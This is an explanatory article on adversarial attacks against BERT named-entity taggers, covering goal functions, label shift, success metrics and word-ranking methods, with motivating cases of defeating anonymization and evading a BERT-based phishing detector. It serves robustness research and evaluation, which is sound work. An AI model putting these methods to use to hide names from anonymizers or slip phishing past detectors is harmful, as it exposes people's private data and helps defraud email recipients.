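# Adversarial text perturbations against BERT-based named entity recognition: crafting them, limiting their change of meaning, and explaining the errors

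## How a BERT entity tagger works and why someone would attack it

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, location or organization. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which U.N. is an organization, Ekeus a person and Baghdad a location. NER is often one component of a larger system, such as a search engine, translation software or a program that removes personal data from documents. Many NER systems start from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. Developers adapt BERT to a particular task by training it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

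These systems do well on clean news text, but they can miss a name after a single typo or after a synonym replaces a nearby word. An adversarial perturbation is a small change of this kind that someone has deliberately searched for.

### From a sentence to a list of names

A tagger is a model that labels every token (a word or a piece of a word). *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, a page from Hugging Face's online course, runs a BERT tagger on the sentence "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn." The sentence contains a person (Sylvain), an organization (Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them) and a location (Brooklyn).

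The tokenizer, a program that runs before the model, cuts the sentence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Common words have a piece of their own, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several pieces, called subwords. "Brooklyn" stays whole, while "Sylvain" becomes S, ##yl, ##va and ##in, and "Hugging" becomes Hu and ##gging, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end of the sentence, so 13 words (counting the full stop) become 19 tokens. A typo can cause the tokenizer to split a familiar word too, because the misspelled form has no piece of its own.

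Each token then enters the model as a vector, the sum of embeddings for the token, its position and its text segment. The model's layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, repeatedly update these vectors with information from the other tokens on both sides. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to do this by picking 15% of the tokens in a text, masking most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the surrounding text. The final vector for "Brooklyn" therefore depends on "work at" and "in" as well as on "Brooklyn". This lets a tagger distinguish Washington the president from Washington the city, but it also lets an attacker change a name's tag by editing only the words around it.

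A single added layer turns vectors into labels. If $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$ (768 numbers in BERT-base, 1,024 in BERT-large), the layer computes

$$z_i = W h_i + b$$

where $W$ has one row per label. The entries of $z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores of the labels. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

$$p_{i,k} = \frac{e^{z_{i,k}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}}}$$

and the label with the highest logit wins. The tagger in the example has nine labels and so produces 19 × 9 = 171 logits for this sentence.

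The nine labels are BIO tags. B marks the first token of a name, I marks a token that continues it, and O marks a token outside any name. B and I are each combined with one of four types: person (PER), organization (ORG), location (LOC) or miscellaneous (MISC). "Hugging Face" should therefore get B-ORG I-ORG. An older variant, IOB1, uses B only where a name directly follows another of the same type. The original CoNLL-2003 files, the most common training data for English taggers, use IOB1. The tagger in the example was trained on data in that format and labels Sylvain I-PER, which is correct under IOB1 but looks like an error when compared with outputs that follow the newer convention.

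Devlin and colleagues' tagger chooses each token's tag separately. It omits the conditional random field (CRF), a layer common in earlier taggers that scores the whole sequence of tags together. Without a CRF, the output layer does not rule out an invalid sequence such as B-ORG followed by I-LOC.

A word split into several pieces has several candidate tags but needs only one. Devlin and colleagues used the vector of the first piece and ignored the tags of the rest. *Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction using Enhanced Table Filling* (2020) compared this rule with three ways of pooling the vectors of all the pieces, and taking the maximum in each dimension worked best on its development data. Training also requires a choice about which pieces to label. Hugging Face's *Token classification*, another page of the same course, copies the word's label to every piece, changing B to I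 after the first. It notes that some researchers label only one piece per word so that long words do not weigh too heavily in training.

The choice of rule can determine whether an attack succeeds on the same model. Suppose a perturbation changes only the tag of ##va, the third piece of "Sylvain", to O. Under the first-piece rule the output stays the same, because that tag isn't used. If the program instead groups pieces by their individual tags, as the course's code does, it returns two persons, "Syl" and "in". A report of an attack should therefore state which rule the tagger used.

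The last step joins neighbouring tags into names. A name continues until the program meets an O, a different type or a new B. The program then uses the tokenizer's record of character positions to recover the original spelling. In the example, it outputs Sylvain (person), Hugging Face (organization) and Brooklyn (location), each with a confidence score that depends on a setting. For "Hugging Face", the score is 0.974 if the program uses the first piece's score, 0.980 if it averages all three pieces and 0.989 if it uses the highest. An attacker who uses the score to judge whether a change is working can therefore reach different conclusions under different settings.

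### How one wrong tag spoils a whole name

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count a name as correct only if it matches the name in the labelled data exactly, and most later work on NER does the same. Three figures follow from this:

- Precision is the share of the names returned that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the names in the text that the tagger returned correctly.
- F1 combines the two: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

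The Sylvain sentence has three names. We assume that the tagger always labels Sylvain and Brooklyn correctly and that only its output for "Hugging Face" varies.

| Output for "Hugging Face" | Wrong word tags | Names returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, organization | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
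| Hugging, organization | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hugging Face, location | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hugging and Face, two organizations | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

In the third row, the tagger labels 12 of 13 words correctly, an accuracy of 92%, but loses a third of its F1. The half-found name counts as two errors because "Hugging" is a false name and "Hugging Face" is missing. Missing the name completely takes two wrong tags but lowers F1 less, because the tagger then returns no false name. A perturbation that trims the edge of a name can therefore lower F1 more than one that hides the whole name. Longer names are also more exposed, because one wrong tag anywhere in a name makes the tagger miss it.

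Devlin and colleagues reported F1 scores, multiplied by 100, of 92.4 for BERT-base and 92.8 for BERT-large on the English test set of CoNLL-2003. Both scores are averages over five training runs, measured on unaltered text.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model errs, though a human reader can still tell the correct answer. *SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021), which presents a software framework for attacking taggers, gives an example from sports news. After "standings" was replaced with "ranking", a BERT tagger that had recognized the ski event "Super G" as a name tagged it O instead. This is a context attack, which alters only words outside the names, whereas an entity attack alters the names themselves.

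An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a change in each token. In a black-box attack, they can only send text and see the output. What the output includes varies a good deal between studies. Simoncini and Spanakis let the attacker see confidence scores, but many deployed services return only the tags. The attacker then cannot see that a change has lowered the tagger's confidence until a tag changes.

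An untargeted attack succeeds if the tagger outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label, such as O in place of B-PER.

Simoncini and Spanakis built their framework on TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, and kept its description of an attack as a search with four parts. A goal function measures how wrong the tagger's output has become. Transformations produce candidate texts, for example by swapping two letters or substituting a word. Constraints reject candidates that have changed too much. A search method determines which candidate to try next. The search stops when it meets the goal or reaches a limit. In their main experiments, the limits were 512 queries (calls to the model) and 120 seconds per sentence.

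This search is what separates an attack from random noise. Write $N(x)$ for the set of changed versions of sentence $x$ that the constraints allow, and let $\mathrm{err}(x')$ be 1 if the tagger fails on version $x'$ and 0 if it does not. A test with random typos estimates the average of $\mathrm{err}(x')$ over $N(x)$. An attack looks for the maximum:

$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \mathrm{err}(x')$$

A tagger's error rate on random perturbations can be much lower than an attacker's success rate. Suppose 2% of the permitted versions of a sentence fool the tagger. The expected error rate in a random test is then 2%, but an attacker who tries 100 versions at random finds at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Real sentences vary, and some have no failing version within the limits. Still, a tagger that handles random typos well may do badly against a search, and an attack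 result is hard to interpret without the number of queries used.

### Two reasons to attack a tagger

An anonymization system runs a tagger over a document and deletes or replaces the names it finds, so any name the tagger misses stays in the published text. In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, a study of Polish taggers, Walkowiak (2025) describes a serious risk that someone could manipulate documents so that confidential information leaks. Missing part of a name may be enough to cause a leak. If the tagger finds only "Silesia" in "Lower Silesia", leaving "Lower" in the text is harmless, but if it finds only part of a person's name, the part left could be the surname.

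The attacker here wants the tagger to label a name O, because labeling a person as an organization doesn't help if the system removes organizations too. F1 is a poor measure of the damage, because a missed name lowers it less than any other error in the table above but does the most harm to the person named. The attack requires someone who wants the leak and can edit the document before the system processes it, which is a fairly narrow case. Ordinary misspellings in medical notes or court files could expose names in the same way without an attacker, and are probably the more common concern.

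Phishing attackers are in a much better position because they write the whole email. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that depends on a BERT tagger. The tagger picks out phrases in which the sender claims an identity, such as the name of a bank or a conference, and phrases that urge the reader to act. A second model matches the claimed identity to an entry in a database of organizations and their official email domains. If the email comes from a different domain and urges the reader to act, the detector raises an alarm.

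If the tagger finds no claimed identity, the detector has nothing to look up and the email passes. Liu and colleagues found phishing emails that got through because they named no clear sender. But the victim still has to believe the message. Shortening Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company, to "KP" may get past the detector, but it also makes the email less convincing. A good adversarial example would avoid this problem by keeping the name obvious to the reader while hiding it from the tagger. In Liu and colleagues' test, however, typos hardly affected the tagger and instead caused errors at the matching step.

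### BERT taggers beside large language models

A large language model (LLM) can also extract names if a user asks for them, but Liu and colleagues found that a BERT tagger was faster and helped their detector catch more phishing emails. Their tagger was a BERT-large model fine-tuned on 1,701 labelled emails. They replaced it with each of two 7-billion-parameter LLMs, LLaMA2 and Mistral, fine-tuned to write out the sender's identity and the requested action. The detector caught 91% of the phishing emails in one benchmark with the BERT tagger, 67% with LLaMA2 and 59% with Mistral. The median time per email was 0.04 seconds with the tagger, 1.92 with LLaMA2 and 2.58 with Mistral. However, the detector raised fewer false alarms with LLaMA2, on 0.33% of legitimate emails compared with 1.19% with the tagger.

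Both of those LLMs date from 2023, so the gap in recall is weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. The tagger is faster by design, since it labels all the tokens of an email in one pass, whereas an LLM writes its answer one token at a time. This speed matters because an organization may receive tens of thousands of emails a day. Liu and colleagues did use an LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, to search the web for each organization's official domains. The search takes about seven minutes per organization and runs offline, while the tagger handles the incoming mail.

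Walkowiak (2025) likewise calls transformer taggers (BERT and its relatives) the standard approach to NER. One of the two systems he tested is a Polish tagger built on RoBERTa, a BERT variant. Both works show such taggers doing jobs in which a missed name has consequences, though neither counts how many are in use.

### Datasets

Most published attacks on taggers use a handful of public datasets.

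- CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from August and December 1996 in which annotators at the University of Antwerp marked persons, organizations, locations and miscellaneous names; its English test set has 3,684 sentences and 5,648 names.
- OntoNotes is a larger collection that mixes news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and web text, and has 18 entity types, including dates and amounts of money.
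- W-NUT 2017 covers rare and newly emerging names in noisy text, and Derczynski (2017), in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, cites the tweet "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", whose name even human experts find hard to detect.
- BC5CDR contains 1,500 abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, with annotations for 4,409 chemicals and 5,818 diseases by the count in *Linking chemical and disease entities to ontologies by integrating PageRank*.
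- The NCBI disease corpus has 793 PubMed abstracts in which, according to *Natural language processing pipelines to annotate BioC collections*, a team of 14 annotators marked 6,892 mentions of diseases.

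## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Researchers developed most text attacks for sentence classifiers, which give a whole text one label. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as favourable. An attack succeeds if changing a few words makes the classifier rate the review as unfavourable, although a human reader would still find it favourable. The attacker can easily measure progress as an increase in $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

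A tagger has a separate correct label for every token, which complicates both steps. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, attacked BERT taggers on news, online discussions and biomedical abstracts. They point out that a sentence can contain several names and a name can contain several words. A change may therefore make the tagger mislabel one name but not the next, or only part of a name, and the tester has to decide which of these outcomes count as a success. Changing a word can also change the correct labels.

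### Label shift

Label shift is a change of text that alters which labels are correct. In an example from *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023), an attack turned "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" into "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". Sydney is a geopolitical entity (a country, city or state), but "soccer" is not a name, so a tagger that labels it O is right. A program that compares the tagger's output with the original labels still records an error. A swap can also create a name. In a Chinese sentence about world peace, the attack replaced the word for "world" with the abbreviation for the World Trade Organization, which should get an organization tag.

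Simoncini and Spanakis took several precautions when they adapted word-level attacks to taggers:

- They froze the names, so the attack could change only the words around them.
- They rejected any replacement that was itself a name, such as "Amsterdam".
- In one attack they also stopped numbers from becoming words ("4" could not become "car").
- If an attack inserted a word, they labelled it O, and they corrected the B and I tags if the new word split a name.

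An attack that changes the names themselves needs a different rule. It should replace a name only with another of the same type. Dirkson and colleagues drew 50 candidates at random from the names of that type in the dataset. Replacing "Japan" with "China" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" makes the sentence false, but the last word is still a location and the tagger should still find it. Broad types allow some odd replacements. In one of Dirkson and colleagues' sentences, "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan, replaced "U.S." *RockNER* (2021) divides most types into finer classes. It sorts 2,203 geopolitical names into 237 classes and offers 42,912 replacements for them.

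Leaving the names unchanged does not always preserve their labels. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, describe a sentence in which "Wilson" is a company because the text mentions its rackets. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes Wilson a person. They tried to avoid this by using only synonyms or words that a language model predicted from the context as replacements. Neither method guarantees that the label stays correct, and they reported no human check.

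Yang and colleagues instead inserted the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence. They never inserted it inside a name, and for their main test they ignored the tags of tokens within two places of the insertion. They say this avoids label shift perfectly, which seems too strong, because they chose the distance of two by trial and a word like "rackets" can determine the type of a name from further away.

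Label shift inflates success rates, but nobody seems to have measured by how much for taggers. Yang and colleagues argue that the true success rates of earlier attacks must be lower than reported, but they give no estimate. Their own comparison has the same flaw, because when they reran two earlier attacks, they counted any change in the predicted tags as a success, which would include the "soccer" example.

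*DecisionRobust* (2026) tested six decision models on a different task, using altered versions of 50 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. It reported attack success rates before and after discarding alterations that failed a check of their labels. The rate fell from 93.9% to 73.5% for Jev and from 64.6% to 16.7% for OpenJEV. KEV looked more robust than AutoTrust before the check (70.2% against 75.5%) but less robust after it (34.0% against 24.5%). The sample is small and the reduction for taggers could differ, but an unchecked success rate is a poor basis for choosing between models.

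### The SeqAttack goal function

An attack also needs a score that rises as the tagger's output gets worse. Simoncini and Spanakis defined one for SeqAttack. For token $i$, let $t_i$ be the correct tag, $y_i$ the predicted tag and $p_i$ the probability that the tagger gives to $t_i$. The token's score is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t_i = \mathrm{O} \\ 1 - p_i & \text{if } t_i \neq \mathrm{O} \text{ and } y_i = t_i \\ 1 & \text{if } t_i \neq \mathrm{O} \text{ and } y_i \neq t_i \end{cases}$$

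and the score of the whole text is

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i g_i$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens that belong to names.

If each word in "Hugging Face in Brooklyn" is one token, a tagger might label "Hugging" correctly with probability 0.9 and "Face" correctly with probability 0.6, but mislabel "Brooklyn" as O (not an entity). The score is the average over the three entity tokens, leaving out "in", which gives (0.1 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

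A score of 0.5 can occur without any tagging mistake, for example when three correct tags each have a probability of 0.5. The score helps guide a search because it shows that a change has lowered the tagger's confidence before any tag flips. A token with a wrong tag already scores 1, so the attack can raise the score only by working on tokens that the tagger still labels correctly. Without probabilities, each token scores either 0 or 1.

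In their main experiments, Simoncini and Spanakis used a stricter version of the function that gives no score to a flip between B and I of the same type. In one of their examples, changing two numbers flipped the tag of "Caen" from B-ORG to I-ORG, which the original function counts as a success and the strict one does not. The strict version is usually fairer for a one-word name. A scoring script from CLARIN-PL, a Polish language-technology project, starts a new name at any I tag that follows an O, so it would still count "Caen" as correctly found in that position.

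For longer names, though, the strict version can fail to count a real error. It gives zero to the flip that splits "Hugging Face" into two organizations, although that error lowers F1.

Simoncini and Spanakis calculated F1 with a library called seqeval. Hugging Face's documentation for seqeval describes a setting that determines whether a name with the right type but wrong B or I tags counts as correct. This setting is also called "strict", but it means a tougher standard for the tagger's predictions, whereas in SeqAttack "strict" means a tougher standard for the attack.

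#### Invented names score nothing

Both versions of the goal function give a score of 0 to every token whose correct tag is O, so an attack gets no credit for making the tagger invent a name. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 measures count only the names in the labelled data. This is true of recall, but precision falls with every invented name. If a tagger correctly finds all three names in a text and invents a fourth, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 drops from 1.00 to 0.86.

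Simoncini and Spanakis's own results suggest that invented names are common. After BERT-Attack, a method that uses BERT to propose replacement words, recall was 88% and precision 72%. (They call the second figure accuracy, but it fits their F1 scores only if it is precision.) For every 100 real names, the tagger therefore returned about 122 names, 34 of them false, while missing only 12 real ones. Unless it broke the missed names into many pieces, most of the false names must have been invented. Some may have been real names that the filter on replacements missed, in which case the error was in the labels.

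TextAttack, the library on which SeqAttack builds, has a narrower goal function for taggers. Its stated aim is to lower the tagger's summed confidence in all names of one chosen type, such as persons. This suits an attacker who wants to hide people's names, but the function does not use the correct labels, so replacing a person's name with "soccer" would lower the sum just as well as fooling the tagger. The code is also worth checking before use, because its test for completion appears to be reversed. It returns true when the sum is above zero, which is the case while the tagger still finds a person.

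### Kinds of error

A tagger can miss a name, give it the wrong type, get its boundaries wrong or tag a name where there is none. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) adds a category for names with both a wrong boundary and a wrong type. Exact-match F1 does not distinguish between these errors. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) calls it the least forgiving measure and describes four ways of matching names that a 2013 competition on drug names used side by side. The table applies them to "Lower Silesia", a location.

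| Output | Error | Strict match | Exact boundary | Partial boundary | Type match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | missed | no | no | no | no |
| Lower Silesia, organization | wrong type | no | yes | yes | no |
| Silesia, location | wrong boundary | no | no | yes | yes |
| Silesia, organization | both | no | no | yes | no |

A spurious name has nothing to match, so it fails all four. *Named Clinical Entity Recognition Benchmark* (2024) describes strict scoring, which counts a name with a wrong type or boundary as two errors and a missed or spurious name as one.

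For anonymization, missed names usually matter more than wrong types. On CoNLL-2003, Dirkson and colleagues' context attack made the tagger completely mislabel 36.3% of names. The tagger missed 47.4% of these, or about 17% of names overall, and gave the rest the wrong type. The NCBI disease corpus has only one entity type, so every complete failure there was a missed name.

### Partial success

Dirkson and colleagues count an attack as a full success only if the tagger mislabels every word of the name. They call it a partial success if the tagger mislabels at least half of the name but not all of it. Their example is "The Republic of China bought flowers", where the tagger should label "Republic of China" as one location. After "purchased" replaced "bought", the tags were:

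| Word | Correct tag | Tag after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Republic | B-LOC | O |
| of | I-LOC | O |
| China | I-LOC | B-LOC |

The tag of "China" has changed too, but Dirkson and colleagues accept a change from I to B within the same entity type, since the tagger still recognizes the word as part of a location. Two of the three words are wrong, so this is a partial success. They don't accept a change from B to I, so the flip of "Caen" would count as a success under their rule, though not under SeqAttack's strict version.

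With a threshold of one half, an attack that makes the tagger drop the first word of a five-word name counts as a failure, because only a fifth of the name is wrong. Exact-match F1 would count the whole name as wrong. For a two-word name, one wrong tag is enough for partial success. On CoNLL-2003, counting partial successes adds another 51.0% of names, which brings the total to 87.3%.

### Names, sentences and F1

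Success rates also depend on what the tester counts and divides by. Suppose an attacker alters five sentences that contain ten names.

| Sentence | Names | Found correctly before | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | the tagger misses one name |
| B | 3 | 3 | the tagger drops the first word of a two-word name |
| C | 1 | 1 | the tagger still finds the name but invents another |
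| D | 1 | 1 | none |
| E | 1 | 0 | none; the tagger still misses the name |

Before the attack, the tagger returns nine names, all correct, and its F1 is 0.947. Afterwards it again returns nine names, but only seven are correct, and F1 is 0.737. The same outputs support all of the following figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names wholly mislabelled, among those found before | 1 of 9 | 11% |
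| Names wholly or partly mislabelled, among those found before | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Sentences with a mislabelled name, among those free of errors before | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Sentences in which any tag changed, among all sentences | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Fall in F1 | 0.947 − 0.737 | 21 points |

The rate per sentence is higher because one wrong name makes the whole sentence count as a success, and sentences with many names give the attack more chances. The denominator should leave out names that the tagger missed before the attack, as in sentence E. Dividing the errors after the attack by all ten names would count a mistake that the attack did not cause.

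Dirkson and colleagues measure success per name, creating a separate altered sentence for each name the tagger originally found. Simoncini and Spanakis measure it per sentence, on 256 sentences in which the tagger originally mislabelled at most 10% of the names. They also report the average share of names mislabelled in the successful sentences. Their results show that the choice of measure affects which attack looks stronger. BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of sentences, and CLARE, which can also insert words, succeeded on 37%. But in the successful sentences, an average of only 20% of names were mislabelled under BERT-Attack, compared with 56% under CLARE. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough success rate per name of 9% for BERT-Attack and 21% for CLARE, close to the fall in recall each attack caused. F1 was 79% after both attacks.

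A success rate can also look much worse than the fall in F1. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) attacked a classifier that sorts medical papers by type. The attack overturned 25.41% of the classifier's correct predictions, but F1 fell by only 0.095. One likely reason is that a success rate counts only predictions that go from right to wrong, while F1 also rises when others go from wrong to right.

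Some published figures are averages over several altered versions of a text, not the result of searching for the most damaging one. Walkowiak replaced one word near a name at a time, made five versions for each name and averaged the results. F1 fell by one to four points. Dirkson and colleagues, by contrast, kept changing words until the tagger had mislabelled the whole name or no words were left to try. Their much higher rates are therefore little evidence of whether their taggers were weaker than Walkowiak's. Walkowiak also calculated F1 over individual tags, including those for words outside names, so his scores are not comparable with the usual F1 over whole names.

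He did report missed names, partly missed names and names given the wrong entity type separately, which is more informative for an anonymization system. These rates need to be compared with those for the unaltered text. On one dataset, his RoBERTa-based tagger missed about 9% of names after he replaced the originals with other names, but it had already missed 5% in the original text.

### What to state when reporting an attack

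A reader can interpret the result of an attack on a tagger only if the report gives:

- what the attack could change (names, context or both), the safeguards against label shift, and the success rate after people have checked the labels
- whether the tester compared the new output with the correct labels or with the tagger's earlier output
- which errors count as success, including partial errors, flips between B and I, and invented names
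- whether the rate is per name or per sentence, with the numerator and denominator as plain numbers, and how the tester treated names that the tagger got wrong at the start
- the number of missed, wrongly typed, wrongly bounded and spurious names before and after the attack
- F1 before and after, whether it covers names or single tags, and the scoring program with its settings
- the tagger's rule for words split into subwords
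- whether each figure describes the most damaging version found or an average over versions, and how many queries the attacker could make

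## Choosing which words to change

An attacker cannot try every combination of word substitutions. A text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method*, a comparison of attacks on text classifiers. For ten words with 50 substitutes each, that is more than $10^{17}$.

Most attacks therefore change one word at a time. A greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the most damaging change, and repeats the search on the remaining words. In the ten-word example, the first round takes 500 queries and the second takes 450. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by first scoring each word once, which takes about ten queries, and ranking the words by score. The attacker then tries the 50 substitutes for the top word, moves on to the next word, and stops when the tagger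 fails. Going through all ten words takes about 510 queries in total, slightly more than the first round of the greedy search.

### Deleting each word

The context attack by Dirkson and colleagues ranks words with a method adapted from TextFooler, an attack on classifiers introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). To score a word, the attacker deletes it, runs the tagger on the rest of the sentence and measures how far the logit of the correct label falls.

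Let $X$ be the sentence, $X_{-w}$ the sentence without word $w$, $Y$ the correct label of one token in the attacked name, and $F_Y$ the logit of that label. If the tagger still outputs the correct label after the deletion, the importance of $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w})$$

If the tagger now outputs a wrong label $\bar{Y}$, the formula also adds the rise in that label's logit:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w}) + F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{-w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$$

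Suppose that deleting a word lowers the correct label's logit from 6.0 to 4.5 and the tag stays the same. The word's importance is 1.5. Deleting another word lowers the correct logit from 6.0 to 3.5 and raises a wrong label's logit from 1.0 to 5.0, so the tag flips. This word's importance is 2.5 + 4.0 = 6.5. (Dirkson and colleagues' prose describes adding the wrong label's raw score, which would give 7.5, but their formula adds only the increase.)

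For a name of several words, the attacker adds up the deleted word's scores for each part of the name. If deleting "work" gives a score of 1.5 for "Hugging" and 6.5 for "Face", its importance for "Hugging Face" is 8.0. Each name gets its own ranking, because the tagger may rely on different words for different names. The attacker needs only one round of deletions for all the names, since every output contains logits for every token.

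Dirkson and colleagues leave out other names and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in"). With a typical stop word list, the Sylvain sentence would have only two candidates, "name" and "work". The attack could not change "in", although that word is probably a good clue that Brooklyn is a location.

The formula has some weaknesses. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if deleting a word lowers every logit by 1.5, the word scores 1.5 although the tagger's confidence is unchanged. The score also jumps when the label changes. Suppose a deletion lowers the correct logit from 6.0 to 4.5 and raises a wrong one from 1.0. If the wrong logit reaches 4.4, the label stays the same and the word scores 1.5. If it reaches 4.6, the label changes and the word scores 5.1. This ranks words that can change a label near the top, which is useful to an attacker,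 but the scores are a poor measure of how much the tagger relies on each word.

Deleting a word also doesn't show how the tagger will respond when the attacker replaces it. The tagger may rely on a word but do just as well with any of its synonyms. One ranking in Yoo and colleagues' comparison accounts for this by multiplying a word's importance by the damage its most damaging substitute does. On short film reviews, with substitutes from the lexical database HowNet, this ranking raised the success rate against a BERT classifier from 53.6% to 73.6% and the average number of queries from 59 to 205.

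### Counting changed names

Walkowiak ran his Polish taggers through an interface that returned only tags, so he could not use logits to rank words. Instead, he masked each word outside the names in turn and compared the tagger's output with its original output. Each masked word scored one plus the number of names that changed, and words belonging to a name scored zero.

Suppose that in the Sylvain sentence, masking "work" makes the tagger lose "Hugging Face" and masking any other context word changes nothing. "Work" then scores 2 and the others score 1, so the ranking identifies the best word to attack but doesn't order the rest. If no single mask changes any name, the ranking is no better than a random order, even if masking some words brings the tagger very close to an error.

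The count also includes changes to every name in the text, so a word can rank high because it affects Brooklyn when the attacker is targeting Sylvain. Counting only changes to the targeted name would fix this without extra computation. Walkowiak did not compare his ranking with a random order, so the small fall in F1 under his context attack could reflect a weak ranking, robust taggers or his averaging over several altered versions.

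### Measuring the length of the gradient

An attacker who has the model's parameters can score all the words at once. CWBA, an attack that changes characters, does this in Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. It starts from a loss that measures how safely the correct label wins:

$$\ell = \max\left(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\ 0\right)$$

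Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, the inner maximum is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and $\kappa$ is a margin, set to 5 for taggers. The loss reaches zero only when the logit of a wrong label exceeds $z_y$ by at least 5.

The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's embedding is a vector. Its length indicates how quickly the loss can change if the embedding moves slightly in the most effective direction. For a word with subwords $t_1, \dots, t_m$, CWBA averages the lengths:

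$$s = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left\lVert \nabla_{t_j} \ell \right\rVert_2$$

It then attacks the one or two words with the highest scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses word rankings to detect adversarial text. It adds the lengths instead, so words with complex forms contribute in proportion to their number of pieces.

Whether the gradient lengths of a word's pieces are averaged or summed can change which word ranks first. Suppose the four pieces of "Sylvain" have gradient lengths of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the single piece "Brooklyn" has a length of 0.9. Averaging ranks "Brooklyn" first, with 0.9 against 0.4, while summing ranks "Sylvain" first, with 1.6 against 0.9. Summing therefore favours rare names, which usually have more pieces.

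A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, but replacing a word or subword changes the embedding a lot. The most effective direction may also not lead to a real word. Gradient length therefore takes little compute to use as a guess about where to start, but the attacker still has to test the actual changes.

### Access and cost

*Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions* (Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2023) ranks words using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients at a series of points between a neutral input and the real one. It needs the same access to the model as ranking by gradient length, but more computation.

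| Ranking | What the attacker needs | Cost of ranking $n$ words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | logits | $n + 1$ queries |
| Counting changed names | tags | $n + 1$ queries |
| Gradient length | parameters | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | parameters | a forward and a backward pass for each point |

Published query counts can make white-box attacks seem to need less computing time than they do. On CoNLL-2003, CWBA needed 3.0 queries on average, while the black-box attacks DeepWordBug and Zéroe needed 47.9 and 49.8. But CWBA also runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find its replacement characters, and a count of 3.0 cannot include them. The count is fair if the attacker has a copy of the tagger and worries only about sending suspicious requests to a live service.

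The claim that Jin and colleagues' attack generates 69% fewer candidates than CLARE has a similar weakness. It compares their attack's limit of ten altered sentences per original with CLARE's average of about 33 queries, which covers only successful attacks. The comparison also leaves out the gradients used for the other ranking.

An attacker can also compute gradients on a substitute model. Jin and colleagues attacked a tagger built on T5, which writes out names as text and so has no tag logits. They took T5's encoder, froze its parameters, trained a labelling layer on top and used the resulting model to rank words. Changing one word per sentence lowered the original tagger's F1 from 47.2 to 38.0. *RockNER*, which changes up to three randomly chosen context words and replaces every name, lowered it to 36.9 but modified more than twice as many tokens. Because the encoder came from the attacked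 model, the experiment didn't test how well a ranking from an unrelated model would work.

### How much ranking helps

Several ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method, suggest that ranking is essential. When Dirkson and colleagues removed deletion ranking from their attack on CoNLL-2003, full success fell from 37.3% to 9.5% of names and partial success from 52.8% to 20.1%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* compared changing ranked words with changing the same share of random words. The classifier's accuracy after the attack was more than 45% higher with random words on all three datasets.

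Liu and colleagues found a large gap on CoNLL-2003 too. F1 fell to 9.1 when CWBA chose words by gradient length but only to 59.4 when it chose them at random. (In their main experiment, the full attack left an F1 of 14.4.)

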